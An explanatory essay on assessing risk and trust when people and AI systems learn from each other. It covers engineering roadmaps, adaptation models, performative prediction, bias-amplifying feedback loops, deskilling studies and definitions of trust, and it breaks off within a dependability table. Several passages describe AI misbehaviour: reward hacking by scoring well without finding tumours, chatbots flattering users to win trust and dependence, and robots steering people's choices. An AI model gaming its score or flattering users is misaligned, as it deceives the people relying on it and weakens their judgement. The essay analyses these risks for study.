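# Human–machine co-learning and how to assess risk and trust when the system keeps changing

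## What co-learning is and why systems engineers want new ways to assess it

In human–machine co-learning, a person and a machine share a task, and each learns over time about the task and about the other. For example, a radiologist might read chest scans with a program that marks spots that look like tumours. She deletes some marks, keeps others and adds the tumours it missed, and every few months the hospital retrains the program on her corrections. Meanwhile, she learns to accept its marks quickly in the middle of the lung, where they are good, and to recheck them near the collarbone, where they are poor. After a year, both the program's marks and the way she treats them have changed.

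A hospital would normally test a program before buying it to find out whether a radiologist can safely read scans with it. But when the radiologist and the program both keep changing, the test result describes an old version of the program, used by a radiologist who barely knew it. Systems engineers, who design such tests and have to defend the results, have been asking since about 2019 for ways to judge risk and trust that still work as both the person and the machine change.

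### Two learners

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which is sponsored by the US Department of Defense and draws on more than 20 universities, made co-learning the long-term goal of its AI research. SERC's *Research Roadmaps 2019-2020* (2019; AI page revised 2021) uses the term for a future in which humans and machines adapt their behaviour by learning "from each other or alongside each other". The word "alongside" makes the definition broad enough to include a radiologist and a program that both got better at finding tumours without learning anything about each other.

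*Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) defines co-learning more strictly. It requires mutual understanding, where each side can anticipate the other; mutual benefit, where each makes up for the other's mistakes; and mutual growth, where both keep revising what they can do. The paper is a proposal for creative work such as design, written before the planned studies, so it offers no evidence that such teams do better. Its most useful idea is that the mismatch between what the two sides expect of each other keeps changing because both sides do.

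The narrower sense matters more for judging risk. What the radiologist has learned about the program determines which of its errors she catches. The program also learns about her, though less obviously. Her corrections reflect her habits and blind spots, so the program picks these up along with the anatomy when it is retrained.

Co-adaptation is a looser term for any mutual change of behaviour, whether or not either side gains lasting knowledge. Suppose the program shows fewer marks after the radiologist has dismissed ten in a row, and she responds by searching the images more closely herself. If the setting resets overnight and she returns to her old routine in the morning, the two have co-adapted, but neither has learned anything.

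Two familiar situations also fall outside co-learning. A vendor may retrain the program on another hospital's archive, so the program learns without her. Or the hospital may keep one version for ten years while she learns its quirks. Both are easier to assess because only one half of the pair is changing.

Trust is a person's attitude that another agent will help her reach a goal when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trustworthiness is the property of the agent or system that makes such trust deserved. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the program's mark on a scan without rechecking it. A tired radiologist with forty scans left may rely on marks she does not trust. Helmholt (2018) defines risk as impact multiplied by probability. Here, that is the harm from a missed tumour multiplied by the probability that both the program and the radiologist miss it.

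Law, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. They treat trust, trustworthiness and the match between them as changing over the history of a system and its users. IDA, a research institute that advises the US government on defence, notes that the evidence an assessor needs depends on whose trust is at stake, and warns that careless use of the word "trust" can hide these differences.

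### What the usual test takes for granted

Systems engineering is the discipline of making the parts of a large system, such as an aircraft or a hospital network, work together to do what its users need. The field's professional society, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), describes it as an interdisciplinary approach to creating systems that meet customer requirements (*A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering*, an issue of its magazine *INSIGHT*, 2026). The work includes identifying requirements, developing and testing the system, and maintaining it in the field.

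Engineers usually agree the requirements, build the system, test it against those requirements and hand it over. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Brown, McDermott and colleagues in the profession's online Body of Knowledge, breaks the validation test into four steps. Engineers obtain a result, compare it with the expected result, work out the degree of compliance, and decide whether that degree is acceptable. If the hospital asks for a program that finds nine tumours in ten, for example, the team might run it on a thousand old scans, find that it detects 93 per cent of the tumours, and accept it. The procedure is sound, but it assumes that the program used next year will be the one the team tested, and that next year's scans will resemble the old ones.

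Brown and colleagues list three difficulties that AI creates for this procedure.

One is that AI systems fail in ways that engineers have not met before. The article takes five such failure modes from the AI safety literature: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the job. If a program were scored on the share of its marks that the radiologist kept, it could raise its score by marking only the obvious tumours. Distributional shift means the inputs stop resembling the training data, as they might when the hospital buys a new scanner. Scalable oversight is a problem for the supervisors, who can check only a small share of what the system does.

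A system's behaviour is also hard to predict and may change. Even a fixed program can surprise its makers when it runs on new data. Some systems keep learning in service, so a compliance check before service covers only their initial behaviour.

The last is a lack of trust in future performance. Deciding whether a result is acceptable takes expert judgement, and the expert has to understand why the result occurred before she can say whether it will hold where people will use the system. Without knowing why the program found 93 per cent of the tumours, for example, nobody can predict with much confidence how well it will do next winter.

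All three difficulties concern the machine. The radiologist appears only as someone who might be unable to trust it, and the list omits the possibility that she changes too. McDermott, Blackburn and Beling (2021), in *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this kind of gap to the profession's practice of treating human activity, machine behaviour, and modelling and simulation as three separate specialities. They expect these to merge once people and machines adapt together in use. Madni (2019) had already made a similar complaint about engineers' models. He argued that existing methods lack a proper treatment of time, cannot improve with use and represent human behaviour too rigidly, and that the software tools treat the human, physical and computing elements in isolation.

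Whatever their view of the discipline, assessors have reason to watch both the human and the machine, because joint output can improve while the human learns less. McDermott, Blackburn and Beling cite work by Daniel Selva on a software assistant for engineering design. The assistant improved the engineers' performance but, as a side effect, could reduce how much they learned. Measuring only the quality of the designs would have missed that side effect. One case from design work cannot show how often this happens. A radiologist who finds more tumours with a program this year may be getting worse at finding them alone, which will matter when the program fails.

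### Where the request came from

Participants at an INCOSE workshop on the future of systems engineering in early 2019 began to speak of "AI for SE" and "SE for AI", soon shortened to AI4SE and SE4AI. AI4SE means using AI to do systems engineering, for instance to draft models or check requirements. SE4AI means applying systems engineering to products that contain AI, and it includes the problem of assessing co-learning.

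That same year SERC's research council drew up its AI roadmap, and McDermott, DeLaurentis, Beling, Blackburn and Bone (2020) presented it to the profession in *AI4SE and SE4AI*, published in *INSIGHT*. They wanted new engineering practices for a coming wave of "automated, adaptive, and learning systems". According to SERC's *INCOSE INSIGHT* (2020), the same issue included articles by Laura Freeman on test and evaluation for AI, and by Paul Collopy, Valerie Sitterle and Jennifer Petrillo on validating autonomous systems that learn.

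McDermott, Blackburn and Beling make the request most plainly in their 2021 book chapter, which presents the updated roadmap. They write that automation is as old as industry, but that co-learning requires "different methods to assess risk and trust in future systems". They add that concepts and metrics for trust need to become more explicit in both the human interaction and the dependability of the machines. "Dependability" is the established engineering term for service that one can justifiably trust.

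The chapter expects AI and systems engineering to develop in three waves, the last of which will need new assessment methods. The first wave brings techniques that make an AI system's decisions transparent to developers and users. The second brings systems that learn but stay robust and predictable enough for critical work. In the third, systems learn from their surroundings while in use, which conflicts with how trust is normally established. Trust normally requires a person to understand a system's performance and validate it against a set of criteria in a known context. If a system invents new behaviour whenever the context changes, the context is no longer known, and this may happen quickly. Engineers would then have to revalidate the system extremely rapidly, even "on the fly", and the chapter says that current practice has no methods for this.

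That argument is persuasive for machines that change quickly but weaker for those that change slowly. The hospital retrains its program every few months, which leaves time to test each new version if someone will pay for it. Speed is part of the hospital's problem, but probably a larger part is that testing a new version reveals little about what the radiologist will do with it.

Discussion of the roadmap continued in a series of workshops. SERC and the US Army's Armaments Center held the first online in October 2020, with more than 70 organisations and over 200 people registered. SERC's report, *Research Workshop* (2020), repeats that current systems engineering practices do not support co-learning and presents this as the workshop's main outcome. According to Pepe and Hutchison's *AI4SE and SE4AI* (2023), the meetings gathered views from hundreds of people in government, industry and universities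 and incorporated them into the roadmap. The sixth workshop, in September 2025, had more than 250 attendees and 60 submitted talks, and one set of sessions was titled "Trust and Bidirectionality" (SERC, 2025). The published summary, which the organisers wrote partly with Google's Gemini, calls for testing throughout a system's life and for a formal qualification process for agents that adapt, which would simulate sensor failures and other adverse conditions before deployment.

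The roadmap changed between its 2021 and 2023 versions, most of all in how it treats trust. The 2021 version defines "Calibrating Trust" as AI systems that adapt themselves while keeping to strict safety, security and policy constraints. This is an odd definition because it describes only the machine and leaves out the person, so there is nothing to calibrate in the sense that Law and colleagues give the word. The 2023 version, which McDermott presents in *SE in the Era of Human-Machine Teaming*, uses nearly the same words to define "AI Resilience" instead. It keeps "Calibrating Trust", now alongside "Building Contextual Human Trust", a goal that McDermott takes from a separate research agenda on human–AI teams. It also renames "Lifecycle Adaptation" to "Lifecycle Adaptation & Trust" and adds "Standards of Trust".

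The 2024 revision keeps these entries. In *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap*, McDermott (2024) arranges some of them as a path from designing the human–machine team, through the architecture of the AI system and the building of human trust in context, to standards of trust. He does not say what such a standard would contain, but he asks whose trust it would serve, using a 1990s fighter aircraft as his example. The aircraft's software combines the sensor readings, identifies a threat beyond the pilot's sight and signals when to shoot. McDermott suggests that a computer scientist would trust the software after seeing the mathematics or a picture of how it predicts, while pilots would want to see its conclusions match their own often enough. An operational evaluator might want to certify that it is safe.

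The pilot's test is less reliable in the hospital. The radiologist may come to trust the program because it agrees with her more each month. But the hospital trains it on her corrections, so their agreement should grow whether or not they are becoming more accurate. If she habitually overlooks a certain kind of shadow, the program can learn to overlook it too, and they will agree perfectly on those scans. Co-learning can therefore make agreement a misleading sign of accuracy, even though it is the sign an expert user finds most natural. This seems a stronger reason for new assessment methods than any the roadmaps give.

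The roadmaps are agendas from a research centre with a defence sponsor and an interest in further research. They record what experienced engineers think is missing, but do not measure how badly the existing methods perform. The general worry also has support outside the centre. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies observe that safety considerations do not always become apparent until a system operates in the real world, and they too set out changes to the systems engineering process.

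### How close co-learning is

Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle report in their article for the 2026 *INSIGHT* issue that many systems engineers think the alarm about AI is overdone. The sceptics have a point, because aerospace and defence systems have contained algorithms with unpredictable outputs for decades, and engineers have learned to work with them. Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle therefore ask when and how AI is different. They say the community has no definitive answer, but they sort the cases in a helpful way.

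Some products contain AI components whose parameters the developers freeze before delivery. The authors give the example of a drone that learned to fly in simulation and picks out targets with a trained classifier. They suggest that engineers might treat such a drone much like an older system during acceptance testing, but that the work before and after testing differs. Because these components are fragile when the context changes, the developers have to know early on where and how people will use the drone, and someone has to watch for drift once it is in the field.

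Generative AI tools are harder to assess, even when nobody retrains them. With a drone, physics tends to dampen erratic behaviour, and the operators are trained. A chatbot has neither protection, since anyone can type anything into it and its output goes straight to the user.

The paper also mentions systems that learn in use, including adaptive algorithms such as Kalman filters, which keep correcting an estimate as new measurements arrive. Another example is visual language models, which can update their knowledge as they encounter new scenes and which developers are evaluating for self-driving cars. On this basis, the paper says the field may soon be closer to the co-learning the roadmap envisioned.

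The hedge is justified, because the article's examples support only half of the claim. A car that learns new scenes is learning by itself, and the article doesn't describe what the driver learns about the car or how the car's learning responds to that. The hospital's program, by contrast, involves co-learning without any exotic technology. Each version is frozen between retrainings, so by the article's reasoning the hospital could accept each one much as it would accept an older system. But the radiologist keeps learning between versions, and her corrections shape the next one.

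The article addresses the difficulty more directly where it recommends expanding the "unit under test" to include interactions between people and AI, among people, and among AI systems. It also calls for test strategies that can handle the complex ways AI-enabled systems change once diverse operators and users start working with them. For the hospital, that would mean testing the program together with the people who read its marks, including the newly hired radiologist who has never corrected it.

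## How people and machines change each other

An assessor who wants to test the hospital's program together with its readers has to know how each changes the other. For example, the program marks a spot near the collarbone, and the radiologist looks closely, sees only overlapping bone and deletes the mark. After a few dozen such deletions, she expects marks in that region to be wrong and starts dismissing them at a glance. That expectation is part of her mental model, her working idea of what the program does well, where it fails and why. Meanwhile, the hospital stores each deletion as a label meaning "no tumour here". Once retrained on these labels, the program marks the collarbone less often, and the remaining marks may well be better than the ones she learned to dismiss. Both have changed by the next round, but she still treats the program like the old one.

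The loop also mixes good evidence with bad. She looked carefully before her early deletions but not before her later ones, and the stored labels don't record which are which.

### What changes, and how fast

The times below are rough, for a system like the hospital's.

| Side | What changes | What changes it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Personal settings, such as how many marks to show | The user's choice, or a rule that responds to her behaviour | Minutes |
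| Machine | Stored memory, such as notes on past cases | Ordinary use | From one session to the next |
| Machine | Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Retraining | Every few months |
| Person | Expectations | Surprises and runs of errors | Within a session |
| Person | Checking habits | Repeated experience and workload | Days to weeks |
| Person | Skill at the task itself | Practice, or the lack of it | Months to years |

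A radiologist may revise her expectations of a program hundreds of times between two retrainings. Then the program changes all at once, and she has to find out how. A chatbot that keeps notes on its user, by contrast, can answer differently from one day to the next with the same weights, so its version number no longer identifies what the assessor tested.

People also have to guess what the machine has learned from them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Someone who shows a robot arm how to fit one chair leg doesn't know whether it can now fit the other three or will break them. The teacher can watch the robot try, or the designers can have it display what it has learned, for example by highlighting the places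 it has learned to reach. The radiologist gets neither kind of help. Her corrections go into an archive, and a different program arrives months later.

Researchers have studied such loops mostly in small experiments. For *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched three databases and selected 92 papers to read in full. They found that authors often use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and they classed about 84 per cent of the work as two-way adaptation. Many of the experiments they list had fewer than 50 participants, and some had ten or fewer.

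### A person who may follow the robot

The bounded-memory adaptation model describes how a person responds when a machine is doing a task differently from them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) used it to control a robot arm. In the model, a "mode" is one way of doing the task, such as turning a table clockwise to get it through a door. When the person and the robot are following different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own.

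The person's memory is assumed to be bounded, meaning that they judge what the robot is doing only from its last k moves. The assumption comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. For the robot arm, k = 1 was enough, since most people who changed their minds were reacting to the robot's previous move.

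The robot can't observe α, so it estimates it by disagreeing and watching what happens. Suppose it allows five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Its average estimate is then 0.5. It moves towards the right-hand bottle on a table while the person keeps pushing the joystick left. Someone with α = 1 would have switched, so the robot rules that value out. The probability of α = 0 doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, and the average estimate falls to 0.25. (This assumes that each side can tell what the other is aiming for. The full model also allows for uncertainty about that.)

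The robot then compares the benefit of reaching the better goal with the penalty for disagreeing with its partner. In the experiment, the researchers set the reward at 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and deducted 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. About three steps of disagreement cancelled out the extra point, so with a stubborn partner the robot soon did better by giving in.

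Fifty-one people used a joystick to have the arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers defined the other one as the better choice. One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, another always followed the person, and a third used the model. With the model, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the better bottle by their last trial. When the robot always followed them, 15 of 17 stuck to their first choice throughout. People trusted the robot that used the model more than the one that ignored them, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. Trust did not differ significantly between the robot that used the model and the one that always followed, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected in groups this small.

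*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same advantage over one-way adaptation when people and robots carried objects together or had to get past each other.

The results show that a robot can change people's minds without losing much of their trust, but not that it should. The robot was right only because the researchers had defined it to be, and the participants had no way to check. A robot that was wrong about the bottles would have led the same adaptable people to the worse bottle by the same method, and their trust ratings might have been just as high.

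Speech makes the effect stronger. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran an online version of the table-carrying task. When the robot only moved, 60 per cent of participants adopted its way of turning the table. When it could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all participants did, with similar trust ratings. Having the robot say that it thought it knew the best way gave participants as much evidence as a command did, but it did not have a similar effect because many of them doubted the claim.

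The model treats α, a person's willingness to follow the robot, as fixed throughout the task, so a person can change strategy but can't become more or less willing to follow. This is an important gap for co-learning, because a radiologist who follows the program into a bad mistake will probably be slower to follow it next time. The robot's estimate of α might fall as a result, but in the model this would mean that she had been less willing all along, rather than that the mistake had changed her.

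### A machine that changes its own data

Predictions are performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, *Performative Prediction*). For example, if a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the outcomes of its loans, the model learns partly from the effects of its own earlier predictions.

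Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. For the hospital, D(θ) would be the scans and corrected marks collected under one version of the program. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the error on a case Z, the performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining does something slightly different. It takes the data collected under the current version, θₜ, and picks the next version to fit them best:

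θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

If this procedure returns the model it started with, that model is *performatively stable*, and further retraining won't change it. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly people react, as how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, so a large γ makes the best fit harder to shift. β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model change, so a large β lets a small shift in the data change the next model more.

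Under this condition, a change in the model leads to a smaller change after the next retraining. If two versions differ by some amount, their retrained successors differ by at most εβ/γ times that amount. If this factor is one half, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round, and at most about 3 per cent of the original distance remains after five rounds. If the factor is one or more, the distance is not guaranteed to shrink.

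The paper illustrates the procedure with a coin that leans away from even odds. The forecaster can see which way it leans, and the lean grows with the strength of the forecast. Suppose the natural lean is 0.2 and each unit of forecast strength adds 0.2. A forecaster who starts with a strength of 0.2 finds that the coin leans by 0.24. After retraining to 0.24, the forecaster finds a lean of 0.248, and with further retraining the forecast soon settles at 0.25.

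Retraining can also cycle without ever settling. Another of the paper's examples can be read as a traffic forecast. If the model predicts that a road will be jammed, every driver avoids it and the road is clear. The model is retrained and predicts a clear road, so everyone takes it and it jams. The forecasts alternate forever between 1 (jammed) and 0 (clear). Retraining never reaches the least bad forecast, which is one half.

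The theorem also requires the error to be smooth and strongly convex, which is the bowl shape described above. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. Modern neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so a hospital that uses one can't rely on the theorem. It could still look for signs of convergence by running each new version on the same set of old scans and checking whether the outputs change less each time.

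Settling down would not make the program good, so an assessor who sees that it has stopped changing can't conclude that it no longer makes mistakes. In the coin example, the stable forecast has a strength of 0.25, but the optimal one is about 0.33. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. This happens when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the reaction is weak enough for retraining to settle but strong enough to make it settle on the worst model. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ, provided that the error also doesn't react too sharply to the data.

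Even the optimal model may not be what anyone wants. In the coin example, the stronger forecast does better because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the hospital scored its program against the radiologist's final decisions, the program could improve its score by making her decisions easier to predict, without finding any more tumours.

The theory also assumes that D stays the same over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. This assumption fails for a radiologist who is learning, because she would use last year's program differently if the hospital reinstalled it now. Performative prediction and the bounded-memory model therefore each describe only one learner. The first has a machine that learns from people whose reactions never change, and the second has a person who changes strategy in response to a robot that already knows the best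 goal.

### Teaching each other on purpose

Researchers at the Dutch applied research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology have tried to design for co-learning. For *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues built a simple computer game in which a person and a robot rescue earthquake victims. Only the robot could clear debris from a doorway, and only the person could treat the wounded. Halfway through, a second earthquake struck. The participant knew that the team now had to re-examine nearby buildings it had already checked. The robot did not know this, and nobody had told the participant that it didn't.

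TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning* summarises an experiment with 35 participants who teamed up with a robot. After the first run, half of the teams completed two learning activities. In one, the robot explained its behaviour by showing what it had known and intended at the time. In the other, the participant wrote a new rule for the robot, which then explained how the rule would change its behaviour. All the teams then played again. People who did the activities learned more about what the robot was missing and how to correct it, but their teams did not perform better.

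A researcher controlled the robot from behind the scenes, following a written protocol. This was a sensible way to study how people learn about a robot, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the machine's own learning goes wrong.

The group's next experiment replaced the hidden researcher with software. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) gave 45 participants a similar rescue game in which each partner lacked facts that the other had. The robot had the information that lifting a jammed door took two rescuers and that standing in a doorway protected a rescuer from aftershocks. The participant knew that mud slowed the rescuers down and that badly wounded victims needed two carriers.

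One group had to learn by watching the robot. Shortly before an aftershock, for instance, it would stop in a doorway, and the participant might work out why. In the other group, if the participant didn't respond, the robot explained that it was taking shelter and then asked the participant to do the same. If that failed too, headquarters sent a message asking why the robot was standing there.

In the group that received the robot's explanations, 18 of 23 participants could say how to tell that an aftershock was coming, compared with 8 of 22 in the other group. Participants with explanations were also caught in the open less often, 8.5 times on average against about 11. But this was the only performance measure with a statistically significant difference, and the one the robot's messages addressed most directly. Both groups rated their trust in the robot about the same. The group with explanations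 found the work more mentally demanding, rating it 9.7 on a 20-point scale against 6.6 in the other group.

Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra effort came from learning that needed more time to bring benefits. That may be right, but the game may also have been too easy for knowledge to matter much. Every team rescued all its victims, and almost everyone worked out the jammed doors without help. Assessors should therefore test knowledge and performance separately, since a radiologist who can describe the program's weaknesses perfectly may still read scans no better with it.

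People in the watching group often misread what they saw. Many thought the robot was doing nothing when it stood in a doorway. One participant who saw the robot walk through mud concluded that robots were allowed to do so and humans weren't. People build a mental model whether or not anyone helps them, and they guess at what they don't know.

The researchers had programmed the software robot to acquire its missing facts once the participant gave the right cue, so it did not learn in the ordinary sense either. They say they were studying only the human side of co-learning. The two experiments are good evidence that explanations help people understand a machine, but they can't show how people keep up with a machine that draws its own, sometimes wrong, conclusions from their behavior.

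### Errors that grow on the way round

A machine can also amplify people's errors and pass them back. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to a machine and back to people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

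The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. It classified 65 per cent of new sets of faces as "more sad", so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

Next, new participants did the task alone and showed almost no bias after some practice, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then did 300 more trials in which they gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change theirs. "More sad" rose to an average of 56.3 per cent of their first answers over these trials, and to 61.4 per cent in the last block, so they had learned the network's bias as well as deferring to it.

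The network exaggerated the bias mainly because the human answers were inconsistent. They matched the true average only 63 per cent of the time, so the faces were of little use for predicting the answers, and the network could improve its accuracy by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on two other sets of labels. The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were correct apart from a 3-point bias, but it classified every set as sad when the labels were random with the same bias.

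The radiologist's careless deletions could do more damage than a consistent preference for one answer, which a hospital might look for, because inconsistency could let the program turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Checking some labels against biopsies should help, because a network trained on correct answers in the experiment was 96 per cent accurate and had almost no bias.

When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants, the bias did not grow. People changed their answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person and 33 per cent of disagreements with the network. What the researchers told them about the source of the answers explained much of this difference. People changed their answer 32 per cent of the time when the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's, and 17 per cent of the time when they labelled the network's answers as a person's.

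A machine's influence can also make people more accurate. In another task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm pushed their estimates in its own direction. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. A radiologist's own account is therefore a poor measure of how much the program has affected her judgement.

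The experiment completed the loop only once, with different people at each stage. The second group showed a larger bias than the first had supplied, as would be expected if the loop amplifies bias. But nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so the bias might have kept growing or levelled off. In the hospital, the same person both supplies the labels and learns from the marks. This could strengthen the feedback, although she also sees biopsy results, and the experiment's participants had nothing equivalent.

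Language models may create a similar loop through flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that leading chatbots commonly agree with users or flatter them. These sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the chatbot, their preference for it and their dependence on it, and made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people. A developer that trains the next version on the answers users prefer will tend to reinforce the flattery. The study supports the effect on people, but whether the flattery is reinforced depends on how each developer uses its feedback.

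### What happens to the person's own skill

Much of the direct evidence on whether people lose skill by working with a machine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible polyps on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

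*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The study compared only examinations done *without* AI software, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

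The drop is large enough to worry about, but the design can't establish that the software caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use the software, and they compared two short periods in one country. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have varied with the season or been falling anyway. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured.

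A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after using the software were not significantly different. The six experienced doctors' share went from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 per cent, with no significant change at any stage.

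Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they were also using the software, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also mention an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had the software. This would fit a change in habit better than a loss of skill. A doctor used to waiting for a highlighted box may search less thoroughly on days without the software, but go back to searching properly once it is gone for good.

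The Norwegian result also does not rule out a modest loss of skill. The software did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The studies counted different things, but their intervals overlap, and both are consistent with a modest loss.

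The software's effect is harder to judge in doctors who are still learning, since they would probably improve over two years with or without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in later examinations for trainees who had learned with the software, but their study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that doctors' unaided detection held up over three years of working with such software, and that the doctors who were already good at it kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues warn that this may simply reflect the passage of time, a problem they also acknowledge in their own trial. To separate the software's effect from that of ordinary experience, researchers would need to follow similar doctors over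 the same months, some with the software and some without, and regularly test both groups unaided.

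## What trust means between people and in engineered systems

Whether a doctor loses skill by working with software probably depends on how heavily she relies on it, which depends partly on how much she trusts it. Psychologists and management scholars carefully defined trust to explain why an employee would confess a mistake to her boss, while computer engineers carefully defined it to determine when one system can safely depend on another. An assessor of the hospital's program needs both definitions, because the radiologist must decide whether to trust the program, and the program is a component that can fail.

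### Trust between people

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other person will do something important to the one trusting, whether or not she can monitor or control them. A radiologist trusts a colleague in this sense when she asks him to read her remaining scans. If he misses a tumour, her patient suffers, and she won't be there to see how carefully he looked.

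People who cooperate may appear to trust each other when they don't. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if their manager would punish any trick, because she then has little at risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees who know that their boss punishes people for bringing bad news can predict his reaction, but they don't trust him enough to tell him. Similarly, if a program predictably misses every tumour behind the collarbone, a radiologist can plan around the failure but has no reason to trust the program in that area.

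Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier accounts, which named from one to ten bases for trust, and settled on three. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Someone can have one without the others. A mentor may know the company thoroughly and be scrupulously honest but have no attachment to an employee, who would then hesitate to admit an error to him. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could wreck the employee's career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

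The model separates trusting someone from taking a risk on them. A person weighs her trust against the risk she sees in the situation, and takes the risk only if her trust is greater. The radiologist might therefore hand over a routine list but keep a difficult case, even though her opinion of her colleague is the same in both decisions. Her opinion of his ability, benevolence or integrity then rises if he does well and falls if he does badly.

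This feedback assumes that the results she has seen came from the party she is now judging. In co-learning that may be false, because the program changes. A good year with the old version raises her trust in the new version, which produced none of those results. The model also covers only one party's trust in the other, and Mayer and colleagues say it is not designed to examine how mutual trust develops. They mention earlier research suggesting that a closely watched employee may take the watching as distrust and cheat when he can. That would give his supervisor reason to watch more closely, so both would keep changing in response to each other.

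### Trust as accepted dependence

Engineers think about trust in terms of failure. Their standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper takes the usual definition of dependability, service that one can justifiably trust, and adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every real system fails sometimes, so someone has to decide what frequency and severity of failure are acceptable.

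Dependability has five attributes, which the hospital could apply to its program as follows.

| Attribute | Definition | For the hospital's program |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It is running when the radiologist opens a scan |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It goes on marking tumours correctly |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Its mistakes do not cost a patient's life |
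| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Neither an intruder nor a bad batch of labels corrupts it |
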